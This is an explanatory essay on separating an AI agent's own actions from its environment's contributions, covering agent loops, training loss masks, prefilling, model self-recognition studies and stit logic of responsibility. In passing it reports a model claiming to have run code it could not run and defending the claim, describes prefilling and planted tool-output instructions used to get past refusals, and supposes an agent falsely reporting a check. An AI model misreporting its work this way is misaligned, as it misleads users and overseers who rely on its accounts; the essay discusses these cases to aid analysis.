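# What counts as an AI system's own action and what its environment contributed

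## The agent loop and a wrong refund as a worked example

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it take actions in a loop. It can search a database, edit a file or issue a payment, read the result, and act again. The outcome depends on much besides the model. A database may return an old record, a user may leave out a fact, a second agent may let a mistake through, and the scoring program may grade the result wrongly. The attribution problem is how to separate the agent's contribution to an outcome from its environment's. Engineers face it when they decide what to repair after a failure, as does anyone who wants to know what a benchmark score measures. Philosophers, logicians and lawyers worked on the same problem for human beings long before, and much of the recent work on AI agents borrows from them.

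A *run* is one sequence of actions and observations, from the task to the final result. Its *outcome* is the state of the world, or the score, at the end. The *environment* is everything that responds to the agent's actions, including tools, databases, websites, users and other agents.

### The loop

*Inference after coding agents* (2026) repeats a common short definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The *harness* is the software that passes messages, tools and limits between model and environment. It first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a description of the machine, and the user's request. The model takes in the prompt as tokens (short chunks of text) and produces new tokens, which form either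 a message to the user or a request to call a tool, such as running a command that prints a file. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user without requesting another tool.

The log of a Codex run records the request and the result as separate items that share an identifier. The model wrote the request, and the machine produced the result. Developers use the same division in training when they mask out the text that the model did not write.

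Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, put one turn of the loop into notation. In simplified form it reads:

$$c_t = \mathrm{build}(s_t), \quad a_t \sim \pi(c_t), \quad (s_{t+1}, o_t) \sim \mathrm{execute}(s_t, a_t)$$

At step *t* the harness builds a context *c* from the current state *s*, which includes the history, the files and the remaining budget. The model then emits an action *a*. Here π is the model's *policy*, the usually probabilistic rule it uses to pick its next action from what it has seen, and ∼ marks a random draw. The harness executes the action, collects an observation *o* and updates the state. A stopping rule ends the run, and a grader scores the whole run from 0 to 1.

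Only the middle expression belongs to the model, and even there the harness determined the model's input. When a Codex conversation grows too long, for example, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items. An action that the model emits also may not be executed. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore use separate symbols for the model's proposal and the executed action, and note that one call to the model may lead to no executed action or to several. Wang and colleagues encountered this problem in an experiment that hid the tools behind a search function. After finding a tool, the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B called it directly by name, but the harness accepted only calls through a special wrapper. The harness rejected such direct calls in 95 of 96 runs on clinical calculation.

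### What contributes to an outcome

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) treat a model, a harness, an environment and the user who delegates the task together as the unit of analysis. They write that "the model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes". For attribution, it helps to split these further into the model's policy, the harness, the tools, the users, other agents, chance and the grader.

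The effects of the policy and the harness are hard to separate because neither produces a result alone. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines an agent harness by four parts: the loop, an interface to tools, management of the model's context, and controls such as limits and verification. All four operate during the task. Wang and colleagues compared the effects of models and harnesses by running five open-weight models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for a total of 8,025 runs. Averaged over four kinds of task, differences between models accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, differences between harnesses for 12%, and the fit between particular models and particular harnesses for another 12%. The remaining 18% came from differences between repeated runs of the same model and harness.

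Those percentages describe how scores varied across the models and harnesses the researchers chose, not how much each contributed to any single failed run. They also change with the selection. On tasks that required finding a fact in a long patient history, changing the harness produced 0.64 times as much variance in scores as changing the model when the comparison included all five models, but 1.45 times as much when it included only three of them.

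*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) distinguishes perception tools, which read data, from reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. A faulty perception tool gives the agent false information, while an action tool turns the agent's mistake into damage. Stein argues that the underlying model determines the tendency to misbehave, while the available tools determine whether misbehaviour can cause harm. Based on downloads of public tools, Stein estimates that action tools grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

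Users supply the goal and may later clarify it, approve a step or take over. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines a user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so one agent can be the user of another. One of the user roles it describes is the approver, who must consent before the agent carries out what it proposes. In systems of several agents, another agent can be the approver.

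*Inference after coding agents* notes that chance affects an agent's results through the random draw of tokens and other variation in how computers run a model. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts at a task has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row. In the medical study, variation between repeated runs accounted for 40% of the variance on the hardest workflows, slightly more than the model did.

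The grader can change the score without changing anything else. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking problem as written, after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result. A grader can just as easily pass a wrong result. Anthropic sketches an evaluation of a refund agent which checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less, sent a confirmation and left the refund marked as processed. Those checks would all pass even if the customer was not owed a refund, because none of them compares the order record with the facts.

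### Action, causation and blame

"Was it the agent's doing?" runs together three questions: what the agent did, what its action caused, and what anyone may blame it for.

Philosophers have shown that the question of what someone did has more than one answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* recounts Donald Davidson's example of a person who flips a switch, turns on the light and thereby alerts a burglar. On Davidson's view these are three descriptions of one act, though alerting the burglar was the only part that wasn't intentional. Joel Feinberg named this the "accordion effect" because a description of an act can stretch to include its consequences or shrink to leave them out. Davidson concluded that people only ever move their bodies, and "the rest is up to nature". For a language-model agent, the text it emits is the closest thing to a bodily movement. "It sent a refund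 request" and "it lost the shop money" may both be true of the same tokens, but the second is true only because of what happened after the agent wrote them.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) counts an actor as causally responsible for a result if its act was a cause, even if not the sole or most important one. Events and facts can be causes too. On this view, a tool's error and an agent's choice can both cause the same result, so finding one cause does not rule out others.

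Blame requires more than causation. If you turn on a light in a hotel room and a short circuit follows, you caused it, but nobody would hold you responsible, since you could not have known. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, uses this case to motivate a definition of responsibility with three conditions: the agent had control over the action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed it could have avoided responsibility for the outcome by acting otherwise. For Beckers, blame also depends on how bad the outcome was and on what the agent would have had to give up by acting otherwise. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, likewise measure blameworthiness relative to what the agent believed, and treat causation separately.

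It is disputed whether any of this applies to an AI system. Beckers needs only a thin notion of control, in which an action is under a system's control if it results from the correct operation of its program. Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can be a cause, but deny that it can be morally or legally responsible. They argue that it is not a moral agent because it cannot choose not to act as it does, and that no legal system recognises it as a person. In their view, the search for someone to blame has to continue to the people and institutions that built, deployed and used the system. This disagreement does not affect whether the system caused the outcome, which is a good reason to keep the questions of cause and responsibility separate. Investigators do not always manage to do so. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that tells people investigating patient-safety incidents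 to avoid the word "cause" because readers associate it with blame.

Judging an action by its result also confuses the questions. Suppose a customer asks a support agent to cancel an order. A careful agent checks the order number, sees that the parcel is still in the warehouse and cancels, but a worker loads the parcel onto a van moments before the message arrives. The customer gets an unwanted parcel even though the agent acted correctly. A careless agent guesses the order number, happens to be right, and satisfies the customer. People find it hard to set such results aside. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) had students rate medical decisions and monetary gambles in five studies. The students knew how each decision had turned out, and also knew that they had all the relevant information available to the person who made it. They rated the same decision more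 favourably when it had turned out well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication of the first study with 692 participants, found the same effect.

Agent runs include both good processes that fail and poor processes that succeed. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an agent that finds the right product in a web shop but is then blocked by a login wall. Its scoring method gives the agent full marks for process and records a failed outcome. *ClawTrack* (2026) reports a run with a perfect task score but a process score of only 0.38, in which the agent spent turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches before it found the answer by chance. *AgentLens* (2026) calls such runs "lucky passes". It also found that 54.9% of the failed coding runs it examined had stayed fairly close to processes known to work.

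A process score is still a grader's judgment, and it can be unfair. *AgentLens* scores a run partly by its resemblance to known good solutions, so a sound but unusual approach may lose marks. Similarly, Anthropic advises against checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee.

### The wrong refund

In this invented example, a shop uses a support agent to handle refund requests. The agent calls an order tool, which returns the customer's order record. On 10% of runs the record is *stale*, meaning it is out of date and makes a refund look due when it is not. The agent refunds at once on 80% of runs. On the other 20% it queries the tool a second time, which always exposes a stale record and has no downside. A second agent, the approver, must pass each refund before any money moves, and it passes 90% of them.

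The three are independent. The support agent is no more likely to re-query when the record is stale, and the approver is no more likely to block a refund based on a stale record. A wrong refund happens only if the record is stale, the agent refunds at once and the approver passes the refund. The probability is therefore 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.072, or 7.2% of runs.

| First record | Support agent | Approver | Share of runs | Wrong refund |
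|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | Refunds at once | Passes | 7.2% | Yes |
| Stale | Refunds at once | Blocks | 0.8% | No |
| Stale | Re-queries | Either | 2.0% | No |
| Current | Refunds at once | Either | 72.0% | No |
| Current | Re-queries | Either | 18.0% | No |

Here too, luck can make a bad action turn out well or a good one turn out badly. In every 100 runs, the agent skips a check that has no downside in 80, but only 7.2 of those 80 (9%) end in a wrong refund. Even if the agent re-queries, confirms that the record is current and requests a refund the customer is owed, the approver may still block the refund.

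In the example, a tool, a policy and another agent each contribute one uncertain part. Chance affects all three, so it isn't counted separately. The other contributors are fixed: the harness executes every call as the agent issues it, the customer asks in good faith, and nobody disputes afterwards that the refund was wrong. Re-querying is free, so the agent can't use expense as an excuse for not checking. The example doesn't specify whether anyone told the agent that records can be out of date, which would matter a good deal for blame but wouldn't change the arithmetic.

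In the run being judged, the tool returned a stale record, the support agent refunded at once, and the approver passed the refund.

Different tests divide this run differently because they vary different things. A test from branching-time logic checks whether the agent's choice guaranteed the result whatever the tool and the approver did. With a structural causal model, an investigator can change the agent's choice while holding the stale record and the approver's decision fixed. In a replay, an engineer restores the run to the moment before the refund and reruns everything from there, including the approver's decision. Shapley values divide the effect among the tool, agent and approver by averaging what each adds over every order in which they could be added.

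## Generated text and supplied text in a model's transcript

The simplest way to divide a run is by who wrote each piece of text. Engineers who train agents treat the tokens the model sampled as the agent's actions and everything else in the transcript as environment. In the wrong-refund case, the agent wrote the order lookup and the refund request. The order tool supplied the stale record, and the approver supplied the decision to pass the refund.

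### Masking tool outputs during training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and a grader scores each attempt. The training algorithm then makes the tokens in better-than-expected attempts more likely and those in worse ones less likely. When the model uses tools, some tokens in the transcript come from a database or a search engine. Engineers therefore use a *loss mask*, a list of ones and zeros, to exclude those tokens from the *loss*, the quantity that training minimises.

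Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, used such a mask to train models that answer questions with a search engine. After each query, the harness inserts three passages from Wikipedia into the transcript. A run earns a reward only if the final answer exactly matches the correct one. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise:

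$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{t} I(y_t)} \sum_{t:\,I(y_t)=1} \min\Big(r_t(\theta)\,A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}\big(r_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\big)\,A_t\Big)\right]$$

The mask $I(y_t)$ is 1 if the model generated the token at position *t* and 0 if the token came from a retrieved passage. The ratio $r_t(\theta)$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced the run. The *advantage* $A_t$ estimates how much better the run went than expected. The clipping limits how far one update can move the model. 𝔼 is the average over questions and runs.

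The sum skips the retrieved tokens, but the model still reads them, because every probability in the ratio depends on all the preceding text. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to query databases, also masks its tool outputs. Without the mask, training would reward the model for memorising the rows the database returned. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises engineers to build the mask segment by segment as they assemble the transcript, and to make the program stop if the loss includes no generated tokens.

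A short calculation shows why the mask suits reinforcement learning. The probability of a run τ is a product of the model's choices and the environment's responses, where $h_t$ is the transcript so far:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\; P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Only the first factor depends on the model's parameters, so only the model's own tokens contribute to the calculation of how to update those parameters. In the refund example, let *p* be the probability that the agent refunds at once. The probability of a wrong refund is then 0.10 × *p* × 0.90, or 0.09*p*. Training can lower *p* but can't change the tool's 0.10 or the approver's 0.90, which determine how much lowering *p* helps. Cutting *p* by ten percentage points prevents 0.9 wrong refunds per 100 runs, and would prevent half as many if the approver passed only 45% of refunds.

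Jin and colleagues tested the mask by training Qwen2.5-7B with and without it. The model trained with the mask answered an average of 43.1% of questions correctly across seven question-answering datasets, compared with 34.3% without it, and did better on all seven. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which replaces the search engine with a simulated one, found a smaller benefit for Llama-3.2-3B. The model's average score was 36.1 with the mask and 34.5 without it, and the mask made no difference on two of the seven datasets.

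Masking is still a training choice, and the most useful mask does not always follow who wrote the text. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) tested removing the mask during supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate recorded runs. They trained Qwen3 models on 50,000 terminal sessions, either on the agent's turns alone or on the terminal's replies as well. The two versions performed about equally well before going through the same reinforcement learning, with no loss on the replies. Afterwards, the 4-billion-parameter model trained on replies succeeded on 7.2% of attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, against 5.6% for the other version. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on replies did slightly worse on single attempts (11.0% against 12.3%) but solved more of the tasks at least once in 16 attempts (27.0%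 against 23.6%). Learning to predict what a terminal will print can teach a model about the consequences of its commands, whereas reinforcement learning without a mask would reward or penalise the model for the printout as if it had chosen it.

*SSRL* (2025), by contrast, masks text the model wrote itself. The model simulates the search engine by generating the "retrieved" passages, and masking them from the loss still improved performance. The model may therefore have written a token even if the loss mask excludes it.

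### When the transcript misleads

A passage's position in the transcript doesn't prove who wrote it. If the model in Search-R1 produces neither a query nor an answer, the harness appends the sentences "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." These sentences are in the first person and directly follow the model's own text, but the model did not write them. The mask that Jin and colleagues define only distinguishes generated tokens from retrieved ones, so it doesn't cover these sentences, although the reasoning behind it would exclude them too.

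In *prefilling*, a developer, an evaluator or an attacker deliberately writes the start of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. Evaluators use it to put a model in situations it would rarely reach by itself, and attackers use it to get past refusals. Under the engineers' rule, the prefilled words belong to the environment and the continuation belongs to the agent. If someone prefilled the support agent's reply with a statement that the record was current, the agent would have written only the refund request that followed. The rule correctly identifies who wrote each part, but the agent might never have written the continuation without the prefilled words.

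Models also write text that looks as if it came from the environment. In 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for running any, and defended such claims when users questioned them. A made-up tool result is the agent's own action, however closely it resembles real output. Suppose the support agent skipped the second query but wrote that it had checked the record again and found it current. Anyone who read only its messages would wrongly think it had been careful. A log that pairs each tool request with its result, as Codex's does, would show that the agent never made the second query.

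Summaries are harder to classify because the same text is output at one step and input at a later one. In *R-Search* (2025), a model searches and then writes down the evidence it has found. The training method masks the retrieved documents but not the evidence, since the model selected and worded it. The same reasoning applies when an agent condenses its own history to save space. If the support agent's summary kept "refund due" but dropped the date of the record, the omission would be the agent's, even though the model only read the summary in the later call. A similar problem arises when an agent writes a file and later reads it back, because the text returns as tool output. The harness has to record where a passage first came from to trace authorship through such steps, which is difficult when a summary mixes the model's wording with facts from a tool.

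Agents also make claims about where ideas came from. *XYEval* (2026), which studies how agents respond to bad advice, uses a language model to search an agent's reasoning for such claims. It collects passages where the agent presents an idea, a plan or a mistake as its own, and separately collects passages where the agent credits the user. If an agent calls the user's suggestion "my initial idea", a reader can correct the error from the transcript alone.

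### Whether models recognise their own words

If models could reliably tell their own words from inserted ones, an investigator could ask a model which words it wrote. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published by Anthropic in 2025, Lindsey (2026) tested how Claude models make this judgment. Lindsey asked a model which word came to mind as it read a sentence, but forced its answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". The next message asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

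Lindsey then repeated the test while altering the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. To find a pattern that represented bread, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model responded to a request to talk about bread, and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. Adding this pattern while the model read the original sentence made the model less likely to disown the word. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 claimed that it had meant to say "bread", made up an explanation, and then backed away from it because it was so odd.

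The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words. In the controls, Lindsey injected either nothing or the pattern for a random other word. Injecting the matching pattern later, during the question about intent, had no similar effect. This suggests that the model compares the word with a stored trace of what it had been about to say, rather than only rereading the conversation and judging whether the word fits. The effect was strongest when Lindsey added the pattern slightly past the middle of the network, and it was larger in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 than in the other Claude models. Lindsey cautions that each experiment used only one or a few prompts, that models never encounter such injections in training, and that a pattern may carry meanings besides the intended word.

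Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) report the closest thing to a replication in *From Simulation to Enaction*, though their authorship means it is not fully independent. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food, started its reply with "Haggis is", and had it report whether someone had prefilled its answer. On five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model assigned "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. They then replaced the model's stored internal state for the request with the state from a request to describe haggis, or the equivalent for the other topics. The probability fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth, chemical elements. A mismatched state also led the model to label text it had written freely as prefilled. This happened on all eight topics they tried, though it depended on when they made the swap.

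Other researchers have mostly retested a different experiment from the 2025 work, in which the model must say whether someone has injected a concept and name it. Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time under the best settings. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) reproduced the detection in large open models, but found that the models could notice an anomaly without reliably identifying the concept. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials. *Introspection or entropy?* traces shifts in open models' answers to how confident the models already were in answering yes or no. These results are relevant to how far to trust concept injection as a method, but none of the studies repeats the test with the forced word.

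Models often misjudge what they wrote even when nobody alters their activations. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, put Lindsey's question to ten open-weight models, using harmful requests where a prefill had changed whether the model refused. On average, the models claimed 25.3% of the prefilled replies as intended. When they denied intending a reply, they mostly cited safety. Editing six models' weights to suppress refusals nearly eliminated the difference between how often they claimed prefilled and natural replies, so much of the apparent recognition may be disapproval of the content. The answers also depended on the question's wording. When asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, three of the Qwen3 models almost always answered no, with or without a prefill.

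In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, to reduce the influence of safety training, and inserted text that argued against the model's usual choice. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9–35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged an untouched reply. With a more explicit prompt, it recognised 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

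Coding runs gave stranger results. Some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to say they had produced a run if it succeeded, which confuses authorship with credit. Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing most of its successful runs. Opus 4.5 sometimes relied on hidden formatting tags that the evaluation software had added to messages from GPT-5.2, and its answers changed when the researchers removed the tags. The harness's log is much better evidence of who wrote a passage than the model's answer.

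### Who wrote the text and who brought about the result

A complete log shows who wrote each string in a run, but not what caused the result. The support agent could write the same refund request whether the record was stale or current, and the approver could pass both. Only the run with the stale record would end in a wrong refund, and the difference would come from text that the agent read but did not write. *MRC-MMAgent* (2026), which trains agents to work in several roles, similarly notes that in training, "masked tokens can still have causal and statistical influence on the final reward". If an attacker plants instructions in a tool output and the agent follows them, the agent still writes the request it sends, but the attacker helped cause the result.

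Omissions are also hard to attribute by token authorship. In the wrong refund case, the agent's most important mistake was failing to query the order tool a second time, and there are no tokens for a query it never wrote. To count that omission as something the agent did, an investigator has to consider what else the agent could have written at that point.

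## Branching-time logic: what an agent's choice guarantees

Stit logic, short for "sees to it that", treats omissions and actions alike. It describes an agent only by the possible futures its choice leaves open, so not querying a database is as much a choice as querying it. The philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff developed the logic from the 1980s, and John Horty and Ming Xu extended it. Under the logic's basic test, an agent sees to a result only if its choice guarantees the result, whatever other agents do and however chance turns out.

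The logic applies to agents whether or not they understand or intend anything, so it covers language-model agents. In *The logic of unwitting collective agency*, Sergot (2008) applied a closely related logic to people, robots and "simple computational devices", and called this kind of agency unwitting because the agent may not know what it is bringing about.

### Moments, histories and choices

Stit logic represents time as a tree. A *moment* is a point on the tree, with a single past and several possible futures. A *history* is one complete path through the tree. "The parcel will arrive tomorrow" may be true on one history through the present moment and false on another, so logicians evaluate a sentence at a moment and a history together.

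At each moment, an agent's options divide the histories that pass through it into sets called *choice cells*. Two histories belong to the same cell if the agent does the same thing at that moment on both. The agent's choice rules out every history outside one cell, and then other agents and chance determine which of the remaining histories becomes actual. An agent can't yet choose between two histories that separate only later.

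Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, give the standard definitions. In slightly simplified notation, they are:

$$m/h \models [x]\varphi \iff m/h' \models \varphi \text{ for every } h' \in \mathrm{Choice}_x^m(h)$$

$$m/h \models \Box\varphi \iff m/h' \models \varphi \text{ for every } h' \in H_m$$

The symbol ⊨ means that the sentence on its right is true at the moment *m* and history *h* on its left. $H_m$ is the set of all histories through *m*, and $\mathrm{Choice}_x^m(h)$ is the cell of agent *x* that contains *h*. So $[x]\varphi$ is true if φ holds throughout the cell that *x* chose, and $\Box\varphi$ is true if φ was inevitable. Logicians call $[x]$ the Chellas stit, after Brian Chellas, who proposed an early version in 1969. Rong and Ding (2025) explain in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on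 interpreted systems* that an agent sees to φ when its action rules out every possibility in which φ is false.

The Chellas stit has an awkward feature. If the sun is going to rise anyway, it rises on every history in every cell, so everyone "sees to" the sunrise. The *deliberative stit* removes such cases by adding that φ was not inevitable:

$$[x\ \mathrm{dstit}]\,\varphi = [x]\varphi \land \neg\Box\varphi$$

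Suppose someone alone in a room flips a switch that never fails. The light comes on throughout the chosen cell and stays off in the other, so the person sees to it that the light comes on. If a timer was about to turn the light on, it would come on in both cells, so the first half of the definition still holds but the second fails.

Belnap and Perloff (*In the realm of agents*, 1993) credit the deliberative stit to Franz von Kutschera and, independently, to Horty. Their own operator is instead true now if some earlier choice by the agent guaranteed the result, which until then could have failed to happen. Like the deliberative stit, it requires both a guarantee and a real alternative.

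### Independence of agents

Standard stit theory also requires *independence of agents*, which means that at any moment, each agent can take any of its options, whatever the others do at the same time. On the tree, every combination of choice cells, one from each agent, shares at least one history. Rong and Ding call independence the signature thesis of stit theory.

Sergot's *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in stit* (2021) quotes two arguments for the condition. Xu held that an option is a real alternative only if taking it is entirely up to the agent. Belnap and Perloff argued that one agent's options can depend on another's choice only if that choice came earlier.

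Independence implies that no agent can see to it that another agent sees to something, which Belnap and Perloff prove for their own operator. For the deliberative stit, suppose *a*'s choice guaranteed that *b* sees to φ. Because *a*'s cell overlaps every one of *b*'s cells, every option *b* had must guarantee φ. But then φ was inevitable, which contradicts the supposition because an agent cannot see to something inevitable.

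People often talk as if one agent can see to it that another agent does something, and Belnap and Perloff use examples from *The Three Musketeers* to explain how. When Queen Anne gets d'Artagnan to retrieve her diamond tags, she sees to it that he has an obligation to retrieve them, but the retrieval itself is his doing. When Cardinal Richelieu gives M. Bonacieux a choice between spying on his wife and returning to his cell, the cardinal sees to it that Bonacieux does one or the other, but not which. In the same way, a user who instructs an AI agent may create an obligation or narrow the agent's options without guaranteeing what the agent then does.

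Sergot doubts that independence always holds. In one example, two agents, *a* and *b*, are in the same room. Either can move to the next room, but they can't both move at once. That leaves three histories: both stay, only *a* moves, or only *b* moves. Independence fails because each agent has the option of moving, but no history combines the two moves. The consequence that Belnap and Perloff proved also fails. When *a* moves, *a*'s choice guarantees that *b* stays. By staying, *b* also guarantees that *b* stays, which was not inevitable. So *a* sees to it that *b* sees to it that *b* stays.

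A defender of independence can answer that both agents are always free to *try* to move, and that something else determines who gets through. This restores independence but requires a more detailed model. Sergot prefers to drop the independence condition, especially where a model treats successive actions as simultaneous. But plain stit logic cannot represent one choice as depending on another, so if an onlooker screams only when someone jumps off a building, the logic counts both the scream and the jump as guaranteeing the death.

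### Contributors and bystanders

Several agents often produce a result that none of them could guarantee alone, so stit logic also defines choice cells for groups. A group's cell contains the histories on which every member does what it actually did. The group sees to a result if the result holds on every history in that cell and was not inevitable.

Sergot illustrates this with a series of bombs. One explodes if either *a* or *b* pushes a button, and both push. Each sees to the explosion, since each push guarantees it. Philosophers call such a result overdetermined. Another bomb explodes only if both push. Neither push alone guarantees the explosion, but the two together do.

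An agent that does nothing can belong to such a group too. Sergot earlier described two agents at opposite ends of a table with a vase on it. If one lifts and the other doesn't, the table tilts, and the vase falls and breaks. Sergot left open which of them, if either, broke it. By the definition for groups, neither agent alone saw to the vase breaking, because the table would have stayed level if the other had acted differently. The two saw to it together, and the agent that stood still was as necessary as the one that lifted.

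The definition includes too many groups, because if a group guarantees a result, so does every larger group that contains it, even if the added members had nothing to do with the result. Sergot therefore looks for *minimal guaranteeing groups*, which would no longer guarantee the result if they lost any member. An agent that belongs to at least one of these groups is a *contributor*. All other agents are *mere bystanders*, a term Sergot takes from Belnap and Perloff.

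Suppose a third bomb needs any two of three pushes, and all three agents push. Each pair is a minimal guaranteeing group, so all three agents are contributors, even though the bomb would still have exploded if any one of them had not pushed. Sergot applies the same method to the 2016 Brexit referendum and finds that the contributors to the Leave result were those who voted Leave and those who abstained. Leave voters were a minority of the electorate and would have lost if everyone else had voted Remain, so guaranteeing the result also required enough people to abstain.

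Lawyers have a similar test, known as NESS, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. Sergot's version starts from the set of all agents, *Ag*:

$$\mathrm{Ness}_G\,\varphi = [Ag]\varphi \land \neg[Ag \setminus G]\varphi$$

A group *G* passes if the actions of all the agents guarantee the result but the actions of the agents outside *G* do not. Sergot shows that the contributors are exactly the members of the smallest groups that pass. An investigator can therefore look for either the smallest groups whose actions were enough to guarantee the result or the smallest groups without which the other agents' actions were not enough, and will find the same agents.

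An agent can take part without contributing, as another of Sergot's bomb examples shows. Officer *a* can work with technicians *c* and *d*, and officer *b* only with *c*. The bomb explodes if at least one officer and one of that officer's technicians push their buttons together. If *a*, *b* and *d* push, the only minimal group that guarantees the explosion is *a* and *d*. Officer *b* is a bystander because *b*'s only technician did not push. If *c* pushes as well, all four are contributors. In a team of AI agents, an agent that writes a faulty report is likewise a bystander if nobody uses the report.

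### Results that depend on chance

These definitions fail when luck could have prevented the result. Suppose *a* and *b* can each carry a vase outside, where rain would ruin it. Agent *a* carries it out, *b* leaves it alone, and it rains. Most people would hold *a* responsible for the ruined vase. Under these definitions, though, neither agent saw to its ruin, and nor did the two together, because it might not have rained. Agent *a* saw to it only that the vase was outside.

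Sergot rejects several simple ways to weaken the test. Requiring that the vase *would* have survived if *a* had acted differently is too strong when there is another agent, because *b* might have carried the vase outside instead. Requiring only that the vase *might* have survived is too weak. It would also make *a* responsible for the rain, since it might not have rained if *a* had left the vase indoors. Requiring that *a* had an option that guaranteed a dry vase fails too, again because *b* might have carried it outside.

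Sergot's solution is to hold the other agents' actions fixed:

$$\mathrm{Could}_G\,\psi = \langle Ag \setminus G\rangle[Ag]\psi$$

The pointed brackets mean "on at least one history where these agents act as they actually did". The formula is true if the members of *G* had a way of acting that, combined with what everyone else actually did, would have guaranteed ψ. Sergot counts a group as responsible for φ if φ happened and the group is a smallest one that could have ensured the opposite. Agent *a* is responsible because, with *b* leaving the vase alone, *a* could have left it indoors, where it would have stayed dry in any weather. Agent *b* is not responsible, because once *a* was carrying the vase out, nothing *b* could do would have guaranteed that it survived. Agent *a* is not responsible for the rain, because no choice could have prevented it.

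Sergot also gives a version in terms of risk. An agent brings about a chancy result if the result happens and the agent saw to it that the result was still possible. In this sense *a* saw to the *risk* of ruin. The two versions always identify the same agents, but may group them differently. Suppose all eight members of a firing squad shoot, each shot may or may not kill, and the prisoner dies. Each member individually saw to the risk of death, but only the whole squad, by holding its fire, could have ensured that the prisoner lived.

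### Adding probabilities

Streit, in *Responsibility in (Non-)Probabilistic STIT*, argues that tests without probabilities can never deal fully with chance. In Streit's main example, someone makes Alice and Bob shoot at an innocent person. Each can load a blank or a bullet. One bullet might kill the victim, and two certainly will. Both load bullets, and the victim dies.

Alice's bullet did not guarantee the death, because Bob might have loaded a blank. She also could not have ensured that the victim lived, because Bob's bullet might have been enough to kill. The same is true of Bob, so neither alone saw to the death or could have ensured otherwise, yet both seem at least partly responsible.

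Streit starts from the principle that agents are responsible for an outcome if they had an option that would have made it less likely. To make this precise, Streit gives each possible world a positive weight. The expression $[G]_{p=k}\varphi$ then means that, given what the group *G* did, the probability of φ was *k*. It is the share of the weight in the group's chosen cell that falls on worlds where φ is true. Streit then offers two definitions of responsibility, which differ in how they treat the other agents:

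$$\text{Others open:}\quad \varphi \land [G]_{p=k}\varphi \land \Diamond[G]_{p=c}\varphi \land k > c$$

$$\text{Others fixed:}\quad \varphi \land [Ag]_{p=k}\varphi \land \langle Ag \setminus G\rangle[Ag]_{p=c}\varphi \land k > c$$

The symbol ◇ means "in at least one possible world". In both definitions, *k* is the probability of the outcome given what *G* did, and *c* is its probability under some alternative. The open definition averages over everything the other agents might have done, while the fixed one takes what they actually did as given.

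Suppose a single bullet kills half the time and Bob is equally likely to load a bullet or a blank. If we hold Bob's choice of a bullet fixed, Alice's choice of a bullet raised the probability of death from 50% to 100%. If we leave Bob's choice open, hers raised the probability from 25% to 75%, so she is responsible by either definition.

In other cases the two definitions give different results. For example, two cyclists meet head-on and will avoid a crash if both swerve to their own left or both to their own right. One swerves left, the other swerves right, and they crash. If each was equally likely to go either way, the one who swerved left had a 50% chance of crashing whichever way they went, so they are not responsible under the open definition. They are responsible under the fixed definition, because swerving right would have avoided the crash. Streit argues that the fixed definition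 is better if agents know what the others will do, and the open one if they don't.

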